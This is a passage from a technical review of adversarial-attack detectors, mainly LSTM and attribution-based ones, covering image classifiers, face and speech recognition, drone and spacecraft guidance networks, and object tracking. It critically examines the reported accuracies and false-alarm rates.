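An LSTM needs a signal of the same length at every step, and distances provide one. In each block, every class $c$ gets a reference point $p_c^{(l)}$, a typical output of block $l$ for that class. The detector replaces the averaged output $o^{(l)}$ with its distances to all the reference points:

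$$e^{(l)} = \big(d(o^{(l)}, p_1^{(l)}),\; d(o^{(l)}, p_2^{(l)}),\; \dots,\; d(o^{(l)}, p_{1000}^{(l)})\big)$$

Each image thus becomes a series of 16 steps with 1,000 distances per step. The LSTM, whose hidden state has 100 numbers, reads the series from the first block to the last.

Carrara and colleagues tried two kinds of reference point. The centroid is the average of the outputs for all $K_c$ training images of the class, and the medoid is the output of one actual training image, the one with the smallest total distance to the others:

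$$p_c^{(l)} = \frac{1}{K_c}\sum_{j=1}^{K_c} o_{c,j}^{(l)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad p_c^{(l)} = \arg\min_{x \in O_c^{(l)}} \sum_{j=1}^{K_c} \lVert x - o_{c,j}^{(l)} \rVert_2$$

Here $O_c^{(l)}$ is the set of those outputs. If five training images gave the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the centroid would be 6, a value near none of them, and the medoid would be 3. For $d$ they tried Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors.

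An example with three classes, three blocks and two features per block shows what the LSTM has to work with. Let the reference points be as follows, with the classes moving apart as the blocks get deeper:

| Block | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 4) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 6) |

A nominal photograph of a truck gives the outputs (0, 1.5), (0, 3.5) and (0, 5.5). The altered photograph of a cat gives (0, 0.5), (0, 2) and (0, 5.5). The Euclidean distances to cat, dog and truck are then:

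| Block | Nominal truck | Altered cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5, 1.8, **0.5** | **0.5**, 1.1, 1.5 |
| 2 | 3.5, 4.0, **0.5** | **2.0**, 2.8, **2.0** |
| 3 | 5.5, 6.3, **0.5** | 5.5, 6.3, **0.5** |

A detector that read only block 3 could not tell the images apart. In the full series, the nearest class (in bold) is "truck" throughout for the nominal image but changes from "cat" to "truck" for the altered one. A cat that the classifier mistakes for a truck without any attack might well show a similar change, so some of the detector's false alarms could come from the classifier's errors.

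### The 2018 experiment

The experiment used 1,000 photographs from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, with 700 for training, 100 for validation and 200 for testing. Carrara and colleagues split the photographs before attacking them, so all altered copies of a photograph stayed in the same set. They kept only successful attacks, which gave 3,254 adversarial test images alongside the 200 unaltered ones.

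Four of the attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and a momentum version of BIM that follows a running average of past gradients. All four used budgets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the three iterative ones took 10 steps of size 20. The fifth attack, L-BFGS, searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, so it has no fixed budget. It took about a hundred times as much computing as the others.

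For comparison, Carrara and colleagues trained a feed-forward network that receives all 16,000 distances at once. These are the AUCs for each attack:

| Detector | L-BFGS | FGSM | BIM | PGD | Momentum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, medoid, cosine | 0.854 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| LSTM, medoid, Euclidean | 0.743 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Feed-forward, medoid, cosine | 0.551 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.907 |
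| Feed-forward, medoid, Euclidean | 0.681 | 0.976 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| LSTM, centroid, cosine | 0.709 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.930 | 0.804 |
| LSTM, centroid, Euclidean | 0.482 | 0.854 | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.872 | 0.769 |
| Feed-forward, centroid, cosine | 0.388 | 0.694 | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.962 | 0.761 |
| Feed-forward, centroid, Euclidean | 0.626 | 0.820 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.885 |

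With medoids, the choice of network hardly matters for the iterative attacks, since all four detectors have an AUC of at least 0.995 on them. The LSTM's lead comes almost entirely from L-BFGS, where its best AUC is 0.854, compared with 0.681 for the feed-forward network. With centroids and Euclidean distance, the feed-forward network is clearly better.

Carrara and colleagues attribute the LSTM's overall lead to its smaller size. It uses the same weights at every block, so it needs only about 4 × (1,000 + 100) × 100 = 440,000, whereas the feed-forward network needs 16,000 × 100 = 1.6 million for its first layer alone. With only 700 different photographs to learn from, the smaller network should be less likely to memorise them. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for the feed-forward network's better results with centroids and Euclidean distance.

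At the equal error rate, the best LSTM was about 99% accurate on FGSM and related attacks and about 80% accurate on L-BFGS. An accuracy of 99% means about two false alarms on the 200 clean photographs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 3.6% for the true false-alarm rate. To catch four in five L-BFGS images, the detector must also flag one in five clean ones.

### Very large steps

The 99% is much less impressive because the attacker's budgets are so large. The smallest, 20/255, is about eleven times the budget in the earlier weighted-sum example and lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 8% of its full range. The largest allows changes of up to 31%.

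The step size also matters. With a budget of 20 and a step of 20, BIM uses the whole budget on its first step, as FGSM would. A pixel that starts at 120 moves to 100 or 140, and later steps can only leave it there or shift it by another 20, so it can only take the values 100, 120 and 140. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of 1, so in the earlier example with a budget of 4, a pixel could take any of nine values. PGD's random start loosens the restriction a little, but attacks this coarse still lose most of the fine adjustment that makes iterating worthwhile, and they probably disturb the layers more than they need to.

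L-BFGS was the only one of the five attacks that tried to keep its changes small, and the only one that often escaped detection. This fits the suspicion that the detector responds mainly to large disturbances. But L-BFGS also differs in other ways, such as aiming for a particular wrong label, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

The detector had also trained on all five attacks, and none of the attacks took the detector into account. Carrara and colleagues called the study preliminary and left better-informed attackers to future work. The study is a good demonstration that the series of layers carries information about an attack, but it is not evidence that the detector would protect a classifier today.

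### The same detector on faces

The closest thing to a replication is *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Massoli, Carrara and colleagues, from the same group. They applied the detector to a network that recognises 500 people, again with 16 blocks. They ran BIM and the momentum attack for 30 or 50 steps, with budgets from 0.03 (about 8/255) to 0.3 of the pixel range. They also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack for up to 1,000 steps. Like L-BFGS, it looks for a very small change that succeeds.

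The LSTM with medoids and cosine similarity again had the best average. Its AUC depended heavily on whether the attacker wanted a particular wrong name:

| Attack | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.986 | 0.929 |
| Momentum | 0.991 | 0.930 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.904 | 0.599 |

An AUC of 0.599 is not much better than guessing. Massoli and colleagues suggest that an untargeted attack stops at the nearest wrong answer, so it barely changes the distances the detector uses. In the toy example, such an attack might push the cat just across the border to "dog" in the last block. For untargeted BIM, the AUC fell from 0.997 on ImageNet to 0.929 on faces. The smaller budgets may explain some of that fall, but the classifier, the images and the number of steps also differed.

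The face experiment is better evidence for the LSTM than the first experiment. Averaged over the attacks, the LSTM beat the feed-forward network with both kinds of reference point and both distances. Its lead was large with cosine similarity but small with Euclidean distance, where the feed-forward network was slightly ahead on untargeted BIM.

Massoli and colleagues also tested the detector on an attack missing from its training data. Face recognition systems usually compare a face's features with stored ones instead of assigning a label, as Massoli, Carrara and Amato (2021) note in the journal version of the study. The new attack therefore changed a photograph until its internal features resembled those of another person. The LSTM with cosine similarity had an AUC of 0.97 to 0.98 when the attack targeted a particular person, but only 0.53 to 0.57 when the features could resemble anyone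 else's.

An LSTM with Euclidean distance did better in that untargeted test, scoring 0.67 to 0.70. Massoli and colleagues present the 0.70 as a sign that the detector generalises. But someone choosing a detector based on the earlier results would have picked cosine similarity, which performed close to chance in the untargeted test.

### Later detectors keep the layers and drop the recurrence

Researchers still look for attacks in a classifier's layers, but the 2025 and 2026 detectors of this kind discussed below do so without a recurrent network. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, start from almost the same idea as Carrara and colleagues. At each block, they store the average output for each class and measure a new image's cosine similarity to every class. They then take a weighted sum of these similarities over the blocks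 to get one score per class. If the highest score is below a threshold, they classify the image as adversarial, because it has not followed any class's path closely enough.

Their attack, an automatic version of PGD, was much closer to current practice than the one from 2018. It used a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and 20 iterations on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 80.3% of the adversarial images for one classifier and 82.8% for another.

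The false alarm rate must have been high. Sun and colleagues pass unflagged images to the ordinary classifier and use the middle layers to label the flagged ones. On clean images, this lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 82.8% for the first classifier and from 92.2% to 80.0% for the second. An unflagged image keeps its original label, so the lost accuracy must come from flagged images. The detector therefore flagged at least 9% of clean images for the first classifier and 12% for the second.

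The same experiment directly supports the idea of an unusual path. The first classifier's final output was right on only 4.9% of the adversarial images, but the true class could still be recovered partway through the network for 44.2% of them, by a vote among the second, third and fourth blocks.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured where the path turns. They compared each clean image with an altered copy and calculated how much the difference between the two grows from one layer to the next:

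$$A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}$$

Here $d_k$ is the average squared difference between the two outputs of layer $k$, and $\varepsilon_A$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the difference is 0.02 at one layer and 0.10 at the next, it has grown about fivefold. The normal limit for each layer is based on the growth under harmless changes to the image. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, 87.5% of attacked copies exceeded the limit at one layer or more, but only 3.6% of harmlessly changed copies did. On average, the largest jump accounted for 70% of the total growth in an attacked image, so the outputs seem to diverge suddenly at a few layers rather than gradually.

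A working detector has no clean copy of the image to compare with, so Yun and colleagues train small networks, using only clean images, to reconstruct the outputs of intermediate layers from the output of the last one. In the toy example, the last block's output for the altered cat is typical of a truck, so the reconstructed middle-block output would also be typical of a truck and would not match the real one. The score is high if the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. They combine this score with a second one that measures how easily slight changes to the image disturb the final answer.

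The reconstruction score uses the average error and how unevenly the errors are spread. Neither depends on the order of the layers, so a detector can use disagreement between layers without processing them as a sequence.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) studies vision-language models, which process both images and text. It likewise computes a score at each of several layers and takes the plain average. It uses several layers because pixel noise mainly disturbs early ones, while an attack on an image's content leaves clearer traces in deeper ones. *NeuroTrace* (2026) argues instead that separate measurements at each layer miss how information passes between layers. Its detector reads a graph of that flow, which preserves more of the connections than a series of layers would.

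The move away from recurrence is not surprising, because a given classifier always has the same number of layers, so its detector doesn't need a recurrent network's ability to handle series of any length. Sharing weights across the layers still saves parameters, which is the advantage Carrara and colleagues claimed for their LSTM.

### Speech has a real time order

A speech recogniser splits a recording into short overlapping frames and outputs, at each time step, a probability for every token in its vocabulary, where a token may be a letter, a Chinese character or part of a word. One sound usually lasts several frames, so consecutive distributions should be similar. Most of them should also give one token a fairly high probability. An attack that makes the recogniser transcribe something else may lower that probability.

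Pizarro, Kolossa and Fisher (2023), in *DistriBlock*, tested this with six statistics of the distribution $p^{(t)}$ at step $t$. Three are simply its largest, smallest and median probabilities. The fourth is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens:

$$H(p^{(t)}) = -\sum_i p^{(t)}(i)\,\log p^{(t)}(i)$$

The other two measure how much the distribution changes by the next step. They are the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its symmetrical relative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

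$$D_{KL}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, p^{(t+1)}) = \sum_i p^{(t)}(i)\,\log\frac{p^{(t)}(i)}{p^{(t+1)}(i)}$$

$$D_{JS} = \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p^{(t)} \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{KL}(p^{(t+1)} \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12\big(p^{(t)} + p^{(t+1)}\big)$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens, a confident recogniser might output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an unsure one (0.60, 0.30, 0.10). The entropy rises from 0.11 to 0.90 and the median from 0.01 to 0.30. If the confident output comes immediately before the unsure one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.42 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.13. Both divergences are zero if the distribution stays the same.

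*DistriBlock* then summarizes each statistic over a recording by its mean, median, maximum and minimum, which gives 24 scores. The simplest detector, which is not recurrent, fits a bell curve to one of these scores on benign recordings and flags any recording whose score is too improbable under that curve. Another non-recurrent detector is a small feed-forward network that takes all 24 scores as input and is trained on 80 benign and 80 adversarial recordings.

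Pizarro and colleagues tested seven speech recognisers, covering English, German, Italian and Mandarin, on clips of up to five seconds. In the targeted attacks, the attacker chose the false sentence. One of these was the Carlini–Wagner attack for audio, and the other, the psychoacoustic attack, also hides the noise where human hearing is least sensitive. The untargeted attacks only had to spoil the transcript, which PGD does with gradients, the genetic attack by trial and selection, and the Kenansville attack by removing some frequencies. These are the average AUCs against clean recordings, with the bell curve fitted to the median probability averaged over time:

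| Attack | Bell curve | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (targeted) | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Psychoacoustic (targeted) | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| PGD (untargeted) | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Kenansville (untargeted) | 0.898 | 0.919 |
| Genetic (untargeted) | 0.597 | 0.694 |

As with faces, targeted attacks are much easier to detect than untargeted ones. The bell-curve detector's score also stayed at 0.970 on the Carlini–Wagner attack when the benign recordings contained background noise. On average, it outperformed an earlier check of temporal dependency in speech, but other researchers had already evaded that check.

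The scores behind these averages differ widely between recognisers. Against PGD, the feed-forward network scored 0.96 on one English recogniser and 0.52 on another. For every recogniser, the genetic attack changed fewer than half the words, which may be why it was so hard to detect.

The AUCs also overstate how usable the detectors were. Pizarro and colleagues aimed for thresholds that would catch at least half the attacks with a false alarm rate of at most 1%. This largely worked for targeted attacks. The bell-curve detector classified 91.6% of recordings correctly with a false alarm rate of about 1%, which implies that it caught about 84% of the attacks. For untargeted attacks, the same rule gave a false alarm rate of 49% with the bell curve and 15% with the feed-forward network.

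Pizarro and colleagues also used knowledge of the detector to build an attack, adding a penalty that pulls the recording's score towards the benign average. On equal numbers of benign and adversarial recordings, the bell curve's accuracy fell to 45%, worse than guessing. But the new adversarial recordings were much noisier. Comparing transcripts before and after filtering out noise brought accuracy back to about 92% with a bell curve and 97% with a feed-forward network, though they had not designed this attack to fool the filter.

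### An LSTM on the recogniser's outputs

The *DistriBlock* results give little reason to expect much from a recurrent detector. Only the two divergences depend on the order of the time steps, and Pizarro and colleagues found them less effective overall than the other statistics. The best statistic was the median probability, averaged over time. It rises when probability spreads over many tokens, as in the example, but Pizarro and colleagues write that its success "remains to be understood".

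Averaging over time works well when an attack replaces a whole five-second sentence. It should work less well when the attacker changes only two seconds of a one-minute recording. If the entropy is 0.11 for ordinary speech and 0.90 for altered speech, as in the example, the average would rise only to 0.14. The maximum entropy would still reveal the attack, but it would also rise after a single cough. A recurrent detector could in principle learn to ignore an isolated jump and raise an alarm after two seconds of steady uncertainty.

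*What Did You Just Say?*, a student project at Stanford University, trained an LSTM for this task. The LSTM read the logits of Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser (the raw scores that the recogniser turns into probabilities) and learned to distinguish ordinary recordings from ones altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack. Its accuracy on the validation data was 99.1%. That figure does not separate false alarms from missed attacks, and it covers only one recogniser and one attack, of a kind that *DistriBlock* also detected easily.

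The students also tried a check without an LSTM. They had DeepSpeech transcribe each recording twice, changing only the length of the window used to prepare the sound, and flagged the recording if the two transcripts differed by more than 40% of their characters. The attack had optimised its noise for one exact way of processing the sound, so this small change usually broke the attack. The check was right on 99.3% of the validation recordings, slightly more than the LSTM.

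## Do changes in the network's explanations reveal an attack during flight?

An attribution is a number that measures how much one feature of an input contributed to a network's output. Researchers developed attributions to explain a network's decisions to people, but a detector can also use them as input. Hickling and colleagues trained an LSTM on attributions from a simulated drone's guidance network, and it distinguished attacked from ordinary flight with an accuracy of about 90%. The spacecraft detector that Wang, Aouf and colleagues built for *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* also uses attributions. It was right on 99% of frames in simulation, but its training and test images overlapped. Only the drone's detector tracks attributions over time, and nobody seems to have tested either detector on a real flight.

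### Dividing an output among its features

Both detectors use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the network's output. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the output when the network has only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the set $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

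Suppose a drone's turn command depends on two features, a wall and a tree. With neither, the command is 0. The wall alone gives 0.6, the tree alone gives 0.2, and both together give 1.0. The wall adds 0.6 if it joins first and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it joins second. Each order has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{wall}} = \tfrac12(0.6) + \tfrac12(0.8) = 0.7, \qquad \phi_{\text{tree}} = \tfrac12(0.2) + \tfrac12(0.4) = 0.3$$

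The two values add up to the full command of 1.0. Suppose an attacker alters the next image so that the wall alone gives 0.1 and the tree alone gives 0.7, while both together still give 1.0. The Shapley values become 0.2 for the wall and 0.8 for the tree. The command is the same, but the network now relies mainly on the tree.

In practice, an attacker wants to change the command too. The drone's detector is based on the hypothesis that an attack makes the network rely on different features, so the attributions change abruptly, whereas in ordinary flight they change gradually. However, the network may also start relying on different features within a few frames when the drone comes around a corner, so the detector has to learn which abrupt changes suggest an attack.

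### How DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values

The exact formula needs the output for every subset of the features. With 48 features there are about 280 trillion subsets. DeepSHAP, the approximation that both detectors use, avoids this by comparing the input with a reference input and passing the differences back through the network, layer by layer. At each unit it computes a multiplier, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input, both measured from the reference:

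$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

It then multiplies these along the path from output to input, as the chain rule does with gradients.

Suppose a unit computes $y = \max(0,\, 2x - 4)$, with an input of 3 and a reference of 1. The inner part, $2x - 4$, rises from −2 to 2 while $x$ rises by 2, so its multiplier is 2. The outer part rises from 0 to 2 while the inner part rises by 4, so its multiplier is 0.5. The product of the multipliers is 1, and multiplying it by the change in $x$ gives a contribution of 2, which equals the change in the output. The ordinary gradient at $x = 3$ is 2, which would give a contribution of 4.

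This is called the rescale rule. Another rule, for more complicated cases, handles positive and negative changes separately. DeepSHAP uses a set of reference inputs, so the attributions depend partly on which ones the developer chooses. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 images from the training data. The attributions for a new image add up to the difference between the network's output for that image and its average output for the references.

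### A drone that steers by depth images

Hickling and colleagues fly a drone through a simulated obstacle course to one of two goals, each 20 metres ahead and 5 metres to one side. Software converts laser scanner readings into a depth image, in which each pixel represents a distance. A network uses this image and the goal's distance and bearing to set the drone's forward speed and turn rate, which can reach 45° a second in either direction. The network learned to steer by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards.

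The attack used BIM to alter the depth image. Hickling and colleagues counted it as successful if it changed the network's output by at least 1 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, which for turning means 30° a second. Using 10 or 20 steps instead of one raised the success rate by 15% to 18%, but the rate levelled off at about 61% (elsewhere they put the limit at 68%). They suggest this is because the attack leaves the goal's distance and bearing unchanged, and these can override a false image. They add that even a badly distorted image produces a command, which may happen to be close to the original.

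As Hickling and colleagues write it, their version of BIM has no clipping step, so $\varepsilon$ limits the change at each step rather than the total change. Ten steps could change a pixel by up to ten times $\varepsilon$, so their $\varepsilon$ values are not comparable with perturbation budgets from other studies.

In the flight tests, the attack began at a random moment. It lasted five consecutive steps because a single wrong command is unlikely to cause a collision. The abstract reports that the share of completed courses fell from 97% to 35%, but these figures come from different set-ups. The 97% is for a drone with an artificial potential field, an extra safety layer that steers it away from obstacles, while the attacked drone flew without one. Without the safety layer or an attack, the drone completed 80% of courses. The attack therefore reduced completion from 80% to 35%, which matches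 the 56% reduction given in the paper's conclusion.

### Three detectors for the drone

Hickling and colleagues first computed an attribution for every pixel of the depth image. With 163,840 pixels and two outputs, this gave over 300,000 values per time step. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the previous layer's values, reached only 56% accuracy on these attributions, against 50% for guessing. A convolutional network, which detects local patterns in images, reached 80% using the attribution images from five time steps. Hickling and colleagues expected the largest attributions in an ordinary image to lie along the edges of obstacles, and an attack to shift them to the pixels it had altered.

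For the LSTM, the guidance network is split in two. The first half turns the depth image into 48 numbers, and the second half combines these with the goal's position to produce the commands. DeepSHAP explains only the second half, so it computes attributions for 48 features instead of 163,840. The LSTM has 100 units and processes these attributions over ten time steps. Four more layers turn its output into a score.

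| Detector | Attributions it reads | Accuracy | Time to compute attributions | Time to run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Pixels | 56% | 13.14 s | 0.056 s |
| Convolutional | Pixels, 5 steps | 80% | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
| LSTM | 48-value layer, 10 steps | 90–91% | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The LSTM scored 91% on the validation data, the figure given in the abstract, and 90% on the test data, the figure given in the conclusion. It is also the only one of the three fast enough to use in flight. The guidance network takes 0.056 seconds to choose a command, and detection brings the full step to about 0.076 seconds. Computing attributions for every pixel would take most of the flight.

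These results don't show that the LSTM's memory caused its lead. The convolutional network used a different signal, a shorter window, and training samples from a different procedure. A fairer test would give the same ten steps of 48 attributions to a feed-forward network. It would also be useful to test an LSTM given the 48 numbers themselves instead of their attributions. Hickling and colleagues report neither test, so it is unclear whether the attributions are needed.

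The training data may not test the hypothesis of an abrupt change either, because they include an attacked example for every time step. This suggests that each adversarial window consisted of ten attacked steps, with no transition from ordinary to attacked flight. If so, the LSTM would have learned what attributions look like under attack rather than how they change when an attack begins. The five-step attack from the flight tests would fill at most half a window, and the LSTM might never have been trained on windows that mix ordinary and attacked steps.

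### Attacks that barely change the command

Hickling and colleagues suspect that the convolutional detector could not be much more than 80% accurate, because an attack that barely changes the command may barely change the attributions. This is consistent with the attacks' 61% success rate. A detector that caught only the successful attacks and raised no false alarms would be right on (61 + 100) / 2 = 80.5% of a balanced test set.

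The LSTM was 90% accurate on balanced data, so its detection rate exceeded its false alarm rate by 80 percentage points, and it must have caught at least 80% of the attacked windows. If the attack success rate on its data was similar, it must have caught some unsuccessful attacks too. This is the best evidence in the study that attributions, or at least the layer they come from, contain information that the command alone does not.

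Hickling and colleagues kept the failed attacks in their test set. They note that an earlier detector scored over 99% after its developers had removed such attacks.

### How often the drone would stop

Hickling and colleagues do not report a separate false alarm rate for the LSTM. Its 90% accuracy could mean an 80% detection rate with no false alarms, a 100% detection rate with a 20% false alarm rate, or anything in between.

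The difference matters because the drone stops at every alarm. The LSTM takes 0.076 seconds a step, so it makes about 13 decisions a second. The drone's speed limit appears to be 1.5 metres a second, so a 20-metre flight takes at least 13 seconds, or about 175 decisions. A false alarm rate of 5% would produce about nine false alarms in a flight without any attack. The rate would have to be about 0.06% for the drone to complete nine out of ten such flights without interruption, assuming that the errors are independent.

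The study gives no detection delay either. If each step takes 0.076 seconds, a five-step attack lasts less than 0.4 seconds. If the LSTM raises an alarm only when half its window is under attack, the alarm comes at the last altered frame. By then, a drone turning at its maximum rate has turned 17°. Whether that causes a collision depends on how close the nearest obstacle is.

### Nine outputs of one image

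Wang and colleagues' spacecraft network estimates a satellite's position and orientation from camera images as another craft approaches it, from 60 metres away to 10. Three of the network's outputs give the position and six describe the orientation. DeepSHAP attributes each output to the 1,000 values in a late layer, which produces a table of nine rows, one per output, with 1,000 attributions in each. Wang and colleagues note in the journal version that the input image has far more values, 1,071,360.

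The LSTM reads the nine rows one after another, so its sequence consists of the outputs for a single image, not of images over time. In *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, an article for the researchers' university, Quadir says the LSTM compares successive images, but the paper's design does not do this.

Wang and colleagues chose an LSTM because an attack on the spacecraft network can disturb all nine outputs at once, so the attributions for those outputs may depend on one another. That is a reasonable argument for reading the nine rows of attributions together, but not for reading them in sequence. A feed-forward network could take all 9,000 attributions at once, but the paper doesn't compare the LSTM with one. Because the detector judges each frame separately, it doesn't have to wait for a window of frames to fill, and an attacker who alters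 every frame is no harder to catch than one who alters a few. But it also can't combine weak evidence from neighbouring frames.

The study used only the one-step FGSM attack, so it provides no evidence about iterative attacks. The attack could change every pixel by up to half its full range at the largest budget, and by up to 0.01 of that range (about 2.6/255) at the smallest.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on equal numbers of nominal and adversarial samples and tested it on three simulated approaches of 2,500 frames each. Attacks began at random, with a probability of 20%, and continued for the next five frames. If the draw took place at every unattacked frame, the attacks covered more than half of each approach. Laboratory tests used camera images of a scale model and longer attacks. These are the shares of frames on which the detector was right, averaged over the three approaches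 in simulation:

| Budget | Simulation | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.99% | 98.44% |
| 0.01 | 97.67% | 90.44% |

The published averages of 99.21% and 96.29% are lower than the plain means of these columns, 99.5% and 97.8%. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The study doesn't report a false alarm rate, but the table allows a rough estimate. At the largest budget, the detector made no errors on 7,500 simulated frames, so it raised no false alarms on the about 3,000 that were nominal. The detector has no memory between frames, so the strength of an attack cannot affect its score for an unaltered frame. Most of the errors at the smallest budget must therefore be missed attacks. This is a much better record than the drone detector's, though all the frames came from one simulated satellite and neighbouring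 frames are very similar.

Weak attacks were the hardest to detect, but in simulation they were harmless. With a budget of 0.01, even 20 consecutive attacked frames never made the spacecraft miss its target position. With a budget of 0.05, ten attacked frames could make it miss if the attack began within 20 metres of the satellite, but the detector was right on nearly every frame at this budget. So the detector caught the attacks that could make the spacecraft miss, at least when they used FGSM. An iterative attack might do more damage with a budget of 0.01. The laboratory results are less reassuring, because attacks with small budgets disturbed the position estimate more than in simulation and the detector missed more of them.

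### Projected noise and a landing on Mars

The European Space Agency (ESA) funded the spacecraft work, and two further experiments appear in ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the project. (GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.)

In one experiment, a projector cast the computed noise onto the model satellite, so the attack was physically present when the camera recorded it. The LSTM's average rate of correct detection fell to 80%, from 96.29% when software added the noise to recorded images. ESA suggests lighting and the camera's own image processing as possible causes. This experiment is the closest the work on attributions has come to a real attack, but the summary does not include a false alarm rate for it.

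The other experiment simulated a landing on Mars. Networks trained by reinforcement learning steered the lander using camera images, and FGSM altered those images. An LSTM and a transformer each learned to detect the attack from 30,000 nominal and 30,000 adversarial sets of attributions. In some tests the attack began at a random step and continued until touchdown, and in others it lasted only 30 steps.

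| Detector | Held-out attributions | Attack until touchdown | Attack for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 97.16% | 96.06% | 90.16% |
| Transformer | 96.58% | 97.89% | 92.92% |

Both detectors were least accurate when the attack stopped before touchdown. ESA explains that the attack leaves the lander in states absent from the detectors' training data, so the detectors have to distinguish an altered image from an unfamiliar situation. Some of the extra errors are therefore probably false alarms on clean images after the attack. Such alarms may do little harm, since an attack did take place. But a gust of wind or a faulty engine could also put a lander in an unfamiliar state, and the detector might then report an attack that never happened.

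As with the spacecraft, the weakest attack was hard to detect but did little damage. An attack budget of 1/255 markedly reduced detection accuracy, but the lander still met the criteria for a successful landing in every test.

### What carries over to classifiers

None of these guidance networks outputs a label. To use attributions with a perception classifier, a developer first has to choose which output to explain, and the natural choice is the score of the assigned label. If an attack changes "pedestrian" to "road", the attributions then refer to a different output, so they may jump even if the activations in the classifier's layers have changed only slightly. This should make successful attacks easier to detect, but the attributions may also jump when a real pedestrian leaves the picture and the correct label changes.

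Some evidence comes from single images. Hickling and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai used a fully connected network to detect attacks on an image classifier from its Shapley values. Most detection rates were above 90%, but they ranged from 12.6% to 100% depending on the dataset and the attack. The fully connected network that Hickling and colleagues tried on their drone did little better than guessing. Attributions may therefore be easier to use with a classifier than with a guidance network, though the two experiments differed in many other ways.

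Modulation classifiers, which identify how a radio signal encodes its data, are another case with labels. In *Information Importance-Aware Defense against Adversarial Attack for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2024), FGSM attacks on such a classifier left some points of the signal with negative Shapley values, meaning those points counted against the classification. Clean inputs can have negative values too, so they don't prove an attack. *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) uses a separate network to decide whether a signal has been attacked. After detection, Shapley values help to find the harmful points so that the receiver can remove them.

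*DetDSHAP* (Hogan and Aouf, 2025) uses Shapley values to explain networks that detect objects from drones. These networks assign labels, so testing an LSTM on their attributions over successive frames would be a natural next experiment.

In the drone and spacecraft experiments, the attacker used gradients only from the guidance network and ignored the detector. Hickling and colleagues leave attacks on the detector to future work. They and ESA also leave open what a craft should do after detecting an attack. According to Quadir, the spacecraft researchers are now working to make the guidance networks harder to fool.

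## Does an object's motion reveal a false label?

A pattern on a screen can make an object detector label a car "person", but the car still moves like a car. A recurrent network that has learned how each kind of object moves can detect this mismatch without access to the classifier's layers. The best-known version caught nearly all attacks that weren't designed to evade it and most of those that were. It caught almost none of the attacks that left the label unchanged and falsified the object's position or size while keeping its motion plausible.

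### Comparing the label with the track

Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, call their detector PercepGuard. It works with cameras on vehicles, where two programs usually run in sequence. An object detector draws a bounding box around each object in a frame and gives it a label. A tracker then links the boxes that belong to the same object from frame to frame. Each object thus has a label $c$ and a track

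$$B = (b_1, b_2, \dots, b_N), \qquad b_i = (x_i, y_i, h_i, w_i)$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the centre of the box in frame $i$, and $h_i$ and $w_i$ are its height and width. An LSTM with 50 units reads the boxes one at a time, and a final layer turns its hidden state into a probability for each class. If the most probable class differs from $c$ after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

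A track gives evidence of an object's class through the shape and position of each box and through how the box moves. Pedestrians' boxes are narrower than cars' and more often near the edges of the picture. In the American driving videos that Man and colleagues used, cars that start at the centre of the picture tend to stay there, because many of them are driving ahead of the camera. Pedestrians on the pavement start near the centre when they are far away and drift to the right as the camera approaches.

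### A pedestrian labelled "car"

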